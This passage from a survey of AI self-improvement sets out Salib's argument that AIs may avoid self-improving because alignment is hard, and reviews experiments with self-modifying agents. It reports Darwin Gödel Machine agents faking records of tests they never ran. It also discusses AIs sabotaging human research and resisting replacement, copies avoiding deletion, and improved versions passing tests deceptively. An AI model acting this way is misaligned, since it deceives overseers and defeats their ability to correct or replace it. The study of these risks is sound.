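The law professor Peter Salib reached a similar conclusion without Gans's two assumptions. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a more capable AI threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons that it threatens people. (He uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act, and takes no position on whether it has feelings.)

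The argument borrows three premises from the standard case for AI risk:

- High ability can go with any goal, good or bad.
- Agents with very different goals all benefit from surviving and from gaining power and resources.
- Alignment, which means getting a capable AI to pursue the goals its maker intends, is hard.

None of these requires a human maker. In Salib's example, a paperclip AI builds a more powerful AI to collect steel for it, and discovers its mistake when the new AI starts dismantling the first AI's hardware.

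An AI may be able to copy its own objective function, the formula that scored it during training, into an AI it builds, whereas people can't write down everything they value as a formula. Salib thinks a plain copy could make things worse. If the function credits each AI only for the paperclips it makes itself, the original AI has built a competitor that is better at making them.

The maker could avoid this by scoring both AIs with one shared function, so that they succeed or fail together. The AIs might still end up with different goals, because an AI can learn to pursue something that only correlated with a high score in training. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests in a setting where chests always outnumbered keys. When the researchers moved the agent to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before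 opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

The same could happen with AIs trained to make paperclips. Suppose the first AI earned its rewards by bending metal into shape and came to value bending. It trains a second AI on the same reward function. The second AI discovers that casting is more efficient, earns large rewards for it and comes to value casting. The second AI is an improvement as measured by the shared reward function, but it wastes metal that the first AI wants to bend. Each now has a reason to disable the other.

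Retraining its own weights instead of building a successor wouldn't help the first AI, because its later self could come to value casting too. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also notes that the two approaches pose much the same problem. To directly pass on its goal of bending, the first AI would have to find that goal among billions of weights, which people don't know how to do either.

Salib expects learned goals to differ from the objective function by default, for three reasons. Many goals earn the same scores in training, so an agent will probably learn a goal other than the objective function first. Concrete goals are easier to plan around than abstract ones. And developers discard systems that show signs of pursuing the score itself.

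A new AI would probably have somewhat different goals, but building it could still be worthwhile. Suppose the first AI's goal is to bend metal, and it expects to bend 10 tonnes if it doesn't build a successor. A successor would bend 100 tonnes if it shared the goal and none if it didn't. Building the successor is then worthwhile if the chance of a shared goal is above 10 percent. If people are about to switch the first AI off and it expects to bend only 1 tonne, a chance above 1 percent is enough. An AI therefore has reason to hold back only if it thinks the danger of different goals is fairly high, or if it expects to do well without a successor.

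People are capable agents, and they are willingly creating more powerful ones that might not share their goals. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* therefore goes too far in claiming that no capable agent would do this, which would make a rapid takeoff by a misaligned AI impossible. Salib concludes only that self-improvement is "somewhat unlikely" even once it becomes possible.

### Six orders in which three abilities could appear

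An AI that can improve itself will hold back only if it sees the risk in doing so and can't yet remove it. Salib's forecast therefore depends on when an AI becomes able to improve itself, recognize that risk, and align the improved version with its own goals.

| Order of appearance | What the AI does | Salib's first rating of the danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves, then pauses until it can align the result | Moderate |
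| Improve, align, see risk | Improves as far as possible without a pause | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it has solved alignment | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as far as possible once it can | High |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as far as possible once it can | High |

Salib thinks an AI will most likely see the risk in self-improvement first, then become able to improve itself, and solve alignment last. To see the risk, it has to know that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also needs skill at advanced machine learning research. Alignment should come last because only a few of the many ways to build a capable AI produce an aligned one, so a search for those few will turn up many unaligned improvements on the way.

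He also points to the evidence available in 2024, when most people could follow the argument for AI risk, few could advance the state of the art, and nobody had solved alignment. GPT-4, then a leading language model, could explain the risk but wasn't very good at machine learning research. Models have since become far better at that research, which fits the order Salib expected. But a model that can explain a risk when asked won't necessarily act on that understanding.

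Salib predicts from this ordering that progress will level off temporarily once AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". That would give people a chance to solve alignment first. People could lose that chance by building superhuman AIs themselves, because those AIs would probably solve alignment before people did and pass on their own goals.

Salib is less worried about the orders rated most dangerous than the table suggests. Most of them put alignment early, which would be likely only if alignment were easy, and in that case people would probably solve it soon too. A critic on LessWrong, the online forum where a shorter version of the article appeared, objected that an AI that can align a successor with itself gives people no protection. Salib's reasoning is consistent with this objection, since it relies on people solving alignment first and using the solution.

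Two limits on the forecast matter more for existing systems. Salib leaves out narrow AIs that people use to improve AI and that have no awareness of their own goals. He calls them a serious danger but doesn't count them as self-improving. The table also treats each ability as something an AI either has or lacks, but an AI may have an ability for one route and lack it for another. The coding agent that repairs software can test a new file-search tool and be nearly certain that the tool won't change the agent's goals. It has no comparable test for retrained weights. The agent could therefore improve its tools without delay and still have good reason to leave its weights alone.

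### Improvements with no new agent in charge

Several commenters on LessWrong argued that an AI could improve without putting a new agent in charge, by getting faster processors, running more copies, learning more about the world or training many narrow systems as tools. One commenter imagined being a human mind running on a computer and said they would happily accept more memory and a faster network. They would be more hesitant to alter their basic algorithms, but expected to get quite far by attaching a calculator and a search engine.

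Salib, who replied under the name petersalib, agreed that some changes are less risky, but thought they were also less likely to transform an AI's abilities. He suggested that "self-improvement" should perhaps mean changes that could plausibly alter a model's goals in unplanned ways. He said people and AIs still face the same problem with those changes.

This reply makes the argument easier to defend by narrowing it. An AI could avoid everything that Salib now counts as self-improvement and still become much more capable, if the gains from safer changes add up. Engineers can measure those gains, and have begun to do so for changes to the scaffold. Changes that are safe for the AI's goals also may not be safe for people. If the paperclip AI doubles its speed and keeps its goal intact, it has taken no risk by its own standard, but people then face a faster AI with the same dangerous goal.

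**Hardware.** Salib accepts that an AI could improve its hardware with fairly little risk to its own goals. He thinks the main drawback is that this could take many complicated steps, perhaps including building a chip factory, which would give people a better chance to notice and intervene. This drawback is much smaller for an AI that can rent extra computers through an ordinary account.

Salib also suggests that a very large gain in speed could give an AI new priorities. A simulated human brain running at enormous speed would find it hard to deal with objects in a world that seemed almost motionless. It would face different trade-offs from the original person and solve problems differently. But it could change its methods without changing its goals. A language model with fixed weights that runs twice as fast will give the same answer to the same input sooner. Salib concedes that a modest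 increase in processor speed is less likely to cause trouble.

Exact copies of an AI start with identical goals, but Salib thinks those goals will probably refer to the agent that has them. If an AI's goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself, it and its copies will compete for metal. He expects such goals because training normally rewards an AI only for its own actions. Large groups can also behave in ways that their members don't intend, as companies and governments do.

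The argument from training is suggestive at best. A coding agent is rewarded when the software passes its tests. It could learn to care about being the one to make the repair or about the software working, and both goals would lead to the same reward. If it cares about working software, a copy can help it achieve that goal.

A commenter proposed limiting the danger by deleting each copy after a short time or at the end of its task, and by forbidding copies of copies. Deleting copies early leaves little time for goals to drift apart. The proposal works less well if Salib is right about self-referring goals, because a copy that wants to bend metal itself has a reason to avoid deletion. The original would then have to enforce the limit, for instance by controlling the machines the copies run on.

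Another commenter asked why an AI couldn't change itself in small steps, check each one and restore a backup if its goals had shifted. Salib answered that the changed system would have the new goals, so it wouldn't want to restore the backup. It might be possible to spot a shift just before it happened, but he doubted that an AI could do this without reading its own weights.

The strength of that answer depends on who holds the backup. If an AI overwrites its only running version, the changed system decides whether to restore the old one, and Salib's point applies in full. The AI could instead keep its current version running, test the changed version in a closed environment and switch to it only if satisfied. The old version would then make the decision, although a capable new version might behave well just long enough to pass. People, who have no stake in the new goals, can also hold the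 backups.

Small changes might also make larger ones safer. An AI that had experimented with tools and add-ons would be more capable and know more about how changes affect it, so it might be able to verify deeper changes that it couldn't have judged at the start. This is a serious problem for Salib, who expects the pause in self-improvement to last until an AI solves alignment "from an unimproved position".

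Whether early improvements help an AI make later ones safely depends on what those early improvements are. Practising with search tools would teach it little about whether retraining will preserve its goal, but a better tool for interpreting weights would help it check. Those checks would also need to be good, because Tětek and colleagues showed that losses can build up when an imperfect optimiser modifies itself.

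### Simple goals and indifferent agents

If an AI's caution about improving itself depends on how hard its goal is to pass on, dangerous AIs may be less cautious than safe ones. One critic of Salib argued that an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, could more easily check that an improved version still had that goal. An AI that cared about human welfare in all its complexity would have to be more careful, so the dangerous AI would improve first.

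Another commenter doubted that having a simple goal helps much, since most of the difficulty might be in giving a successor any goal at all. Salib's account of learned goals supports this doubt. "Bend metal" is a short phrase, but if the goal exists only as a pattern across billions of weights, the AI can't copy the phrase into its successor. The objection from simplicity is stronger for an AI whose designers wrote its goal out explicitly, or for one that has written out its own goal, as Omohundro expected AIs to do.

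Some goals would be easy to satisfy through almost any successor. *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM?* considers AIs whose goal is to become better at improving capabilities. ("Foom" is slang for a very rapid rise in ability.) These AIs wouldn't need successors that shared their detailed values. They would only need to avoid damaging the world so badly that progress stopped, and each successor would have the same interest in avoiding that.

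Other AIs might not care about preserving their goals. Even if 99 AIs out of 100 refuse to build a successor for fear of losing their goals, the one that doesn't mind will build it. The usual reply is that hardly any AI would be indifferent, because of the standard argument for goal preservation. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) applies that argument to a paperclip maximiser.

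That reply covers agents that pursue a steady goal in the world, and language-model agents may not fit that description. One commenter gave the example of an agent asked to speed up a small program for a graphics chip. It will probably rearrange the operations and test that the output still matches, without considering whether the faster program might help train a rival. Such an agent can contribute to its own replacement just by doing its task, even if it has neither the drive Omohundro describes nor the fear Salib describes.

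Competition could push even a cautious AI to build a successor, because it might expect another company's AI to build one anyway. Some people justify their own part in the AI race the same way. Salib thinks AIs might cooperate better than people do, because they could show each other their code and exact copies could predict each other's plans. But the first AI able to improve itself would have no other such AI to coordinate with, and there might be only a few others for some time.

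Salib adds that these AIs might even hold back human researchers by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their code or producing false results. The AIs would have a further motive to do so, because people tend to stop running old models once better ones exist. He presents this as a way in which AIs might save people from superintelligence. However, AIs that avoided self-improvement this way would also be deceiving the people responsible for them and resisting replacement, so they would not be corrigible.

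The table compares the routes from the point of view of an AI that wants to keep its goals. "Argued" marks entries based on reasoning rather than measurement. "Disputed" marks entries on which participants in the debate disagree, or would have to disagree given their other views.

| Route | Risk to the AI's own goals | Expected gain | Reversibility | Visibility to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the scaffold | Low for tools, higher for a prompt or memory that carries the goal (argued) | Small for each change, perhaps large in total (disputed) | High if someone keeps the old version (argued) | High, since people can read the edits (argued) |
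| Retrain the weights | High (argued) | Large (argued) | A backup is easy to keep, but the changed AI may resist its use (disputed) | The training run is easy to see, a change of goal is not (argued) |
| Get faster hardware | Low for modest gains (argued), uncertain for enormous ones (disputed) | Moderate to large (disputed) | High (argued) | High for a chip factory, lower for rented computers (argued) |
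| Run copies | Low if the goal concerns the world, high if it refers to the agent itself (disputed) | Large for work that divides easily (disputed) | High if copies accept deletion (disputed) | Depends on who controls the machines (argued) |
| Start narrow sub-agents | Low if they can't gather power (argued) | Moderate to large (disputed) | High while the parent controls their resources (argued) | High if people record every process (argued) |
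| Train a successor | Highest (argued) | Largest (argued) | Low once the successor has taken over (argued) | High, because it needs a large training run (argued) |

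## Experiments with agents that rewrite the software around a fixed model

Researchers have studied self-improvement through the scaffold more than any other route, mainly for practical reasons. People can read each edit, test it the same day and undo it if it fails. The weights stay fixed, so nobody pays for a training run, and a higher score must come from the scaffold or from chance. Coding agents are especially suitable because changing a scaffold is a coding task.

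An early example was the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023. STOP took a program that used a language model to improve other programs and ran it on its own code. Later systems let an agent edit much more of its scaffold, but *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes that opening more parts to editing has sometimes made agents behave worse. It can also be hard to know what to edit. In one study, methods for diagnosing failures from ordinary logs found the decisive step only 14.2 percent of the time.

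Gödel Agent (2024) could replace parts of its own program while running. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places it before the Darwin Gödel Machine in a line of work inspired by the Gödel machine.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The original Gödel machine needed a proof that a rewrite would help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with test results. Their first agent had a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), a short prompt and two tools. One tool ran commands, and the other viewed and overwrote files, but only whole files at a time. The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only this one, and adds to it in rounds:

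1. The system picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement, written like a bug report.
3. The parent makes the change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 test tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt a further 140.
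5. The system stores every child that still works, even if it scores lower than its parent.

For the first step, an agent that solves a share α of its test tasks and has n working children gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves 50 percent of its tasks and has four working children has a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40 percent and has no children has a weight of 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to pick it.

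Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench (real problems from open-source Python projects) and Polyglot (programming exercises in several languages). On SWE-bench, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent, compared with 51 percent for the best open-source agent designed by people on the same 200 tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

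The successful edits were ones a programmer might have made. They let the agent view a few lines of a file, replace a single piece of text, and make several attempts at a task, from which a model chose the best. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded them. Some agents also faked records of tests they had never run, according to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system.

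On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent. The smaller gain on the full benchmark is a better estimate of the improvement, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours agents that happened to do well on those 50 tasks.

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
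|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second version imitates the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison developed at about the same time. The last version had no archive and made no progress on Polyglot, because it couldn't go back to an earlier agent after a bad edit.

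The comparison on SWE-bench isn't quite fair, because the full system's two-week run cost about $22,000, while the runs with a fixed editor or no archive cost about $10,000 each. Better agents also tended to be more expensive to run, probably in part because some attempted each task several times, so some of the gain may come from more computation per task. Luck is a less likely explanation, at least on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

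### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine treats a high score as a sign that an agent will have good descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) found that it is a weak sign. After each run, the researchers compared the scores used to choose parents with the best result that any descendant achieved. The correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 0.44 and 0.27 for SICA.

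An agent can score well and still be a poor parent. For example, an edit might solve a few more test tasks but leave the code so tangled that later edits break it. Wang, Piękos and colleagues therefore judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. Their estimate of an agent's promise is

tasks passed by the whole clade / tasks attempted by the whole clade

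Suppose agent A passes 6 tasks out of 10 and each of its two children passes 3 out of 10. Together, A and its children (its clade) have passed 12 out of 30, or 40 percent. Agent B passes 4 out of 10, but its children pass 6 and 8, so its clade has passed 60 percent. The Darwin Gödel Machine would give more weight to A's score because it is higher than B's, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B because its clade has the higher pass rate.

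The system draws a random success rate for each clade from the range that the clade's results make plausible, then edits the agent whose clade gets the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range, so it can be chosen even if its estimate isn't the highest. As the budget runs out, the ranges narrow and the choice depends more on past results.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also wastes fewer tests. After each task, it either tests an existing agent again or creates a new one, rather than putting every new agent through a whole batch of tests. It creates one when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

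Wang, Piękos and colleagues prove that a system could make the same choices as the original Gödel machine if it knew a clade's true promise, which is the expected score of the best agent the clade will eventually contain. Their real system has only an estimate of this value. The proof also assumes that tests are repeatable, that only the final agent matters and that searching for proofs uses no resources.

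They gave each of the three systems the same starting agent and up to 800 tests.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

On SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by only two tasks out of 60, too few to show that it finds better agents. Its saving in processor time is more convincing, though some of it comes from running tests and edits in parallel so that processors don't sit idle. SICA's run on SWE-bench failed after 360 tests because its queries had become too long for the model.

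The clade estimate predicted the best descendant better than the other measures, with correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, its lead on SWE-bench is smaller, with a correlation of 0.51 against 0.44 for SICA's measure.

A longer run used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark, and raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. The score also rose from 34.8 to 40.1 percent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used. The resulting agent solved one more of these tasks than SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, did with the same model.

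However, a successful clade doesn't prove that its first agent was good at improving itself. The agent's code may have been a good base for any competent editor to build on. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to apply the improver to a different starting agent.

### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the instructions that o1 follows when it suggests improvements. It also assumes that an agent that gets better at its task gets better at editing itself, which is less plausible when the task isn't coding. An agent that becomes better at writing poetry doesn't necessarily become better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, first released in March 2026) combines the agent that does the task and the part that improves it in a single program that can edit all of its own code.

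The first version was deliberately simple, with a worker that made one call to a language model and returned the answer. The improver received the number of rounds left and the locations of the code and past results, and it could change anything in the program. But Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept the tests and the model fixed, and in the main experiments they also fixed the rule for choosing parents.

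They ran the system on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. They ran each method five times, for 100 rounds each time. The table gives median scores on tests that the search had not used.

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0 | 0.06 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |
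| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0 | 0.21 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.59 | 0.35 |

The rise from 0 to 0.71 overstates the improvement, because the first agent scored 0 for putting its answers in the wrong format, and random guessing would score 0.5 on an even mix of accepted and rejected papers. The adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is a better comparison. Hyperagents scored slightly higher than it on both tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. The advantage of Hyperagents is that nobody had to adapt its improver to each task. On Polyglot, Hyperagents raised the score from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

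Hyperagents made changes to its improver that included a performance tracker, which recorded every generation's score and compared recent averages with earlier ones, and a lasting memory for explanations and plans. In one note, the improver wrote that generation 55 judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, while generation 64 was more balanced, and it suggested combining their methods. When generation 66 accepted 94 percent of papers, the improver recorded that an earlier edit had overcorrected and wrote stricter criteria for rejection.

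Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested whether these changes would help with an unrelated task. They took programs from the earlier runs, froze their improvers and gave each one 50 rounds to develop a worker to grade solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. They transferred the improver and worker separately so they could tell which was responsible for any gain.

| Improver | Starting worker | Median gain | 95 percent interval |
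|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0 | 0 to 0.13 |
| Original | Transferred | 0.10 | 0 to 0.56 |
| Transferred | Original | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Transferred | Transferred | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the improver. This is good evidence that a system can improve its improver in ways that carry over to another field. Agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced no gain on the same test, which suggests that that system's earlier success depended on the human adaptations.

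The original improver is a weak baseline, though, because it usually failed to produce a working grader in 50 rounds. Hyperagents reached 0.61 from the original program and 0.64 from a transferred one when it had 200 rounds and could keep changing the improver. That difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the transferred improver led to better graders in the end, although it did give the system a head start.

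### Rewriting a research agent on a fixed budget

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Weco AI's AIDE² as two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a program, guided by a visible score. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code and keeps a rewrite only if it raises the average score on hidden data. Every candidate agent gets the same dollar budget for each task, so a higher score can't come from a larger budget.

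The outer agent was Weco's commercial research agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, and the inner agent ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. In eight days, the outer agent tried 99 rewrites, seven of which passed. The inner agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's commercial agent, which people had developed over two years.

About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the visible score, so a system that relied on that score alone would have accepted many changes that didn't help on the hidden data. Srikanth and colleagues also tested the final agent on four benchmarks not used in the search.

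| Benchmark | First agent | Final agent | Weco's commercial agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (points) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Machine learning contests (percentile, from 0 to 1) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Machine learning research code (improvement) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Weather forecasting (gain in skill) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent clearly beat Weco's agent in programming contests, but the differences on the two machine learning benchmarks were within the noise. In weather forecasting, the final agent found much the same solution in all three runs, while Weco's agent found a comparable one at most once.

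Much of the gain probably came from using the budget better. The first agent always refined its best program so far and included the full history of its attempts in every prompt. The final agent switched among five drafting strategies and read only a short summary of past attempts. By the end of a run, its prompts were 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, which left money for more attempts.

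Some accepted code had no effect. One new rule, meant to stop the agent from choosing a program that had scored well by luck, never changed which program the agent chose. Srikanth and colleagues say they don't know which parts of the final agent account for its performance. Chance can also send the search in a bad direction, because a rewrite with a lucky score becomes the starting point for later ones.

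### Improving without test scores

All these searches run candidate agents on many tasks, which takes time and can favour changes that help only on the chosen benchmark. In November 2026, Ren, Rong and colleagues, in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), introduced ELITE, which uses no task scores to guide its changes. In each generation:

1. A language model reads the agent's code and proposes seven improvements.
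2. The agent implements each one on a separate copy of its code.
3. Simple automatic checks discard any copy that doesn't run or lacks a required function.
4. The model reads the remaining copies, decides which changes are compatible, and writes a new version that combines them.
5. The new version replaces the old one if it passes stricter checks, which include a short trial of its tools and main program.

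In one case, one copy had gained the ability to read all of a command's output, another reported whether the command had succeeded, and the combined version could do both.

Ren and colleagues ran ELITE and its two rivals with the same starting agent and model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The rivals used scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their search. None of the systems used the other two benchmarks until the search was over.

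| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 | $8 |

The two systems guided by scores gained more than 26 points on the benchmark they were using and almost nothing on the others. This weakens the earlier evidence that the Darwin Gödel Machine finds generally useful changes. In the original experiments, the agent it developed on SWE-bench doubled the starting agent's score on Polyglot, from 14.2 to 28.9 percent. The 2026 starting agent already scored 64 percent on Polyglot, so better tools may have helped less.

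To see what task scores would add, Ren and colleagues also tried a version of ELITE that tested the seven copies in each generation and kept the best one instead of combining them. This version scored 91.7 percent on SWE-bench Pro, higher than any system in the table, but only 70 and 62 percent on the other benchmarks. The size of the difference is uncertain because this was a single run, but the pattern is what we would expect if repeated selection on a benchmark fits an agent to that benchmark.

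Without the automatic checks, the average score across the three benchmarks fell to 52.0 percent, below the starting agent's 62.7 percent. The checks confirm only that an agent runs, not that it is better than the last one. In a run that Ren and colleagues examined afterwards, two of the five accepted updates lowered the score, and ELITE had no way to detect this.

### How much the fixed model limits the gains

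Ren and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus. ELITE raised the Qwen agent's score on SWE-bench Pro from 33.3 to 45.6 percent, still well below the DeepSeek agent's starting score of 60 percent. The same model wrote the edits and solved the tasks, so a weaker model could limit progress both by writing worse edits and by solving fewer tasks.

A better scaffold can make up for a weaker model. In AIDE²'s programming contests, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 points with the final scaffold, while Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, scored 1,796 with the first scaffold on the same budget. The first scaffold did worse partly because of a simple flaw, which let prompts grow past the models' limits and ended 48 runs early. In the machine learning contests, the final scaffold made no measurable difference to Fable 5's results.

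The Darwin Gödel Machine's results also varied when Zhang, Hu and colleagues changed the model. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0 percent of tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5 percent with the improved one, even though the search had used an older model. With the scaffold developed on Polyglot, the same model's score on that benchmark rose only from 35.6 to 36.8 percent. A scaffold can therefore work well with a model it wasn't developed for, but the size of the gain depends on what the model already does well.

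Stronger models can still benefit from scaffold changes. With Claude Opus 5.5, ELITE improved mini-swe-agent, an established coding agent, from 71.7 to 83.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro. The gains were 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6 on Polyglot. Nobody has shown how far such gains can go before further progress requires a better model.

### Whether one improvement speeds up the next

The systems differ in how much of the improvement process they could change. The table lists what each could edit and the main parts, besides the weights, that stayed fixed.

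| System | Could edit | Stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver program | The measure of success |
| SICA | The coding agent's code | The tests and the rule for choosing parents |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's code | The tests, the archive rules and the instructions for suggesting edits |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The coding agent's code | The tests and the rules for choosing agents to edit or test |
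| Hyperagents | The worker and the improver | The tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents |
| AIDE² | The research agent's code | The outer agent, the hidden tests, the budget and the acceptance rule |
| ELITE | The coding agent's code | The procedure for proposing and combining edits, and the automatic checks |

People kept control of the evaluator in each of these systems, but that is starting to change. Ren and colleagues point to the Red Queen Gödel Machine, another 2026 system, which revises its evaluation criteria during the search.

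AIDE²'s main run doesn't meet Liu and colleagues' definition of recursion, even though its developers call it recursive self-improvement, because the outer agent never changed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each new agent edits itself, so better coding can lead to better edits. About 51 percent of the agents it produced could still edit code, compared with 33 percent when the first agent made every edit. The version with a fixed editor also stopped improving sooner. This suggests that self-modification helps progress continue, but not that progress gets faster.

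Acceleration would mean that later improvements take less time or money than earlier ones of similar value. In the ELITE run that Ren and colleagues examined, the first accepted update raised the score from 60.0 to 81.7 percent, and the next four added only 5 points in total. The remaining tasks were probably harder, so this slowdown doesn't prove that the improver got worse.

A more direct test compared AIDE²'s old and new improvers, which reached almost identical final scores. The rewritten research agent came close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for Weco's agent. That would be a substantial gain in speed if it held up, but each agent had only three runs, and the results varied too much to rule out chance. Srikanth and colleagues considered a conclusive test too expensive. For now, the best evidence that a better scaffold speeds up later improvement is the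 Hyperagents transfer test, in which the original improver could barely improve anything.

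## Experiments with retrained models, copies and sub-agents

An agent with fixed weights can improve only as much as better tools and instructions allow. Retraining removes that limit, but each attempt requires more resources. An agent can also get more work done without retraining by running copies or sub-agents.

### A model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that lets a language model help decide what it trains on, a choice people normally make. SEAL shows the model new material, such as a passage of text, and the model writes a "self-edit". This contains training data based on the material and sometimes training settings, such as how far each step should move the weights. SEAL then trains the model on the self-edit.

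The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a self-edit turns the current weights θ into new weights θ′:

θ′ = train(θ, self-edit)

SEAL tests the new weights, for example by asking the model questions about the passage without showing it the text. In the outer loop, the model writes five self-edits for each passage, and SEAL tries each one from the same starting weights. The model then trains on the self-edit that helped most, which teaches it to write better ones.

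Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds of the outer loop on a model with 7 billion weights, using 50 passages in each round. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly after learning either one passage at a time or 200 passages together.

| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
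| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. With one passage, the outer loop made the small model's notes about as useful as those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. With 200 passages, the total gain was 11.1 points, including 8.3 from notes the model could write before the outer loop.

In a second experiment, the model chose from a menu of ready-made tools and training settings to prepare for visual puzzles. After the outer loop, 72.5 percent of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20 percent before. The test used only eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues picked because a small model could solve them with the right settings. A configuration designed by people solved all eight.

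When the model learned passages one after another, its accuracy on earlier ones fell as the edits accumulated, although it didn't collapse. This is the weakness that matters most for repeated self-improvement, and nothing in SEAL penalised it. A coding agent that retrained itself every night on new projects could become worse at the projects it had learned a month earlier, and tests on the new material wouldn't reveal it.

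*STABLE* (2025) adds a step to SEAL's loop that tests each edit before keeping it, and rejects or scales down edits that would cause too much forgetting. This protects only the abilities that the tests cover, and a model has too many abilities to retest them all after every edit.

Testing already takes a lot of computing time. SEAL has to train and test a model to score each self-edit, which takes 30 to 45 seconds, so the 500 self-edits in the two rounds would take one machine roughly four to six hours. Each passage also needs questions with known answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these itself while it can still see the passage, but people would then give up some of their control over the evaluator.

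SEAL is recursive in a limited way, because training improves how the model writes later edits. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that changes the scaffold. SEAL, however, restricts self-edits to data and settings and applies them with a fixed procedure. Gains shrank with further rounds of the outer loop.

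### Models that set their own questions

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of one model without any questions or answers supplied by people. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and the other, the Solver, answers them.

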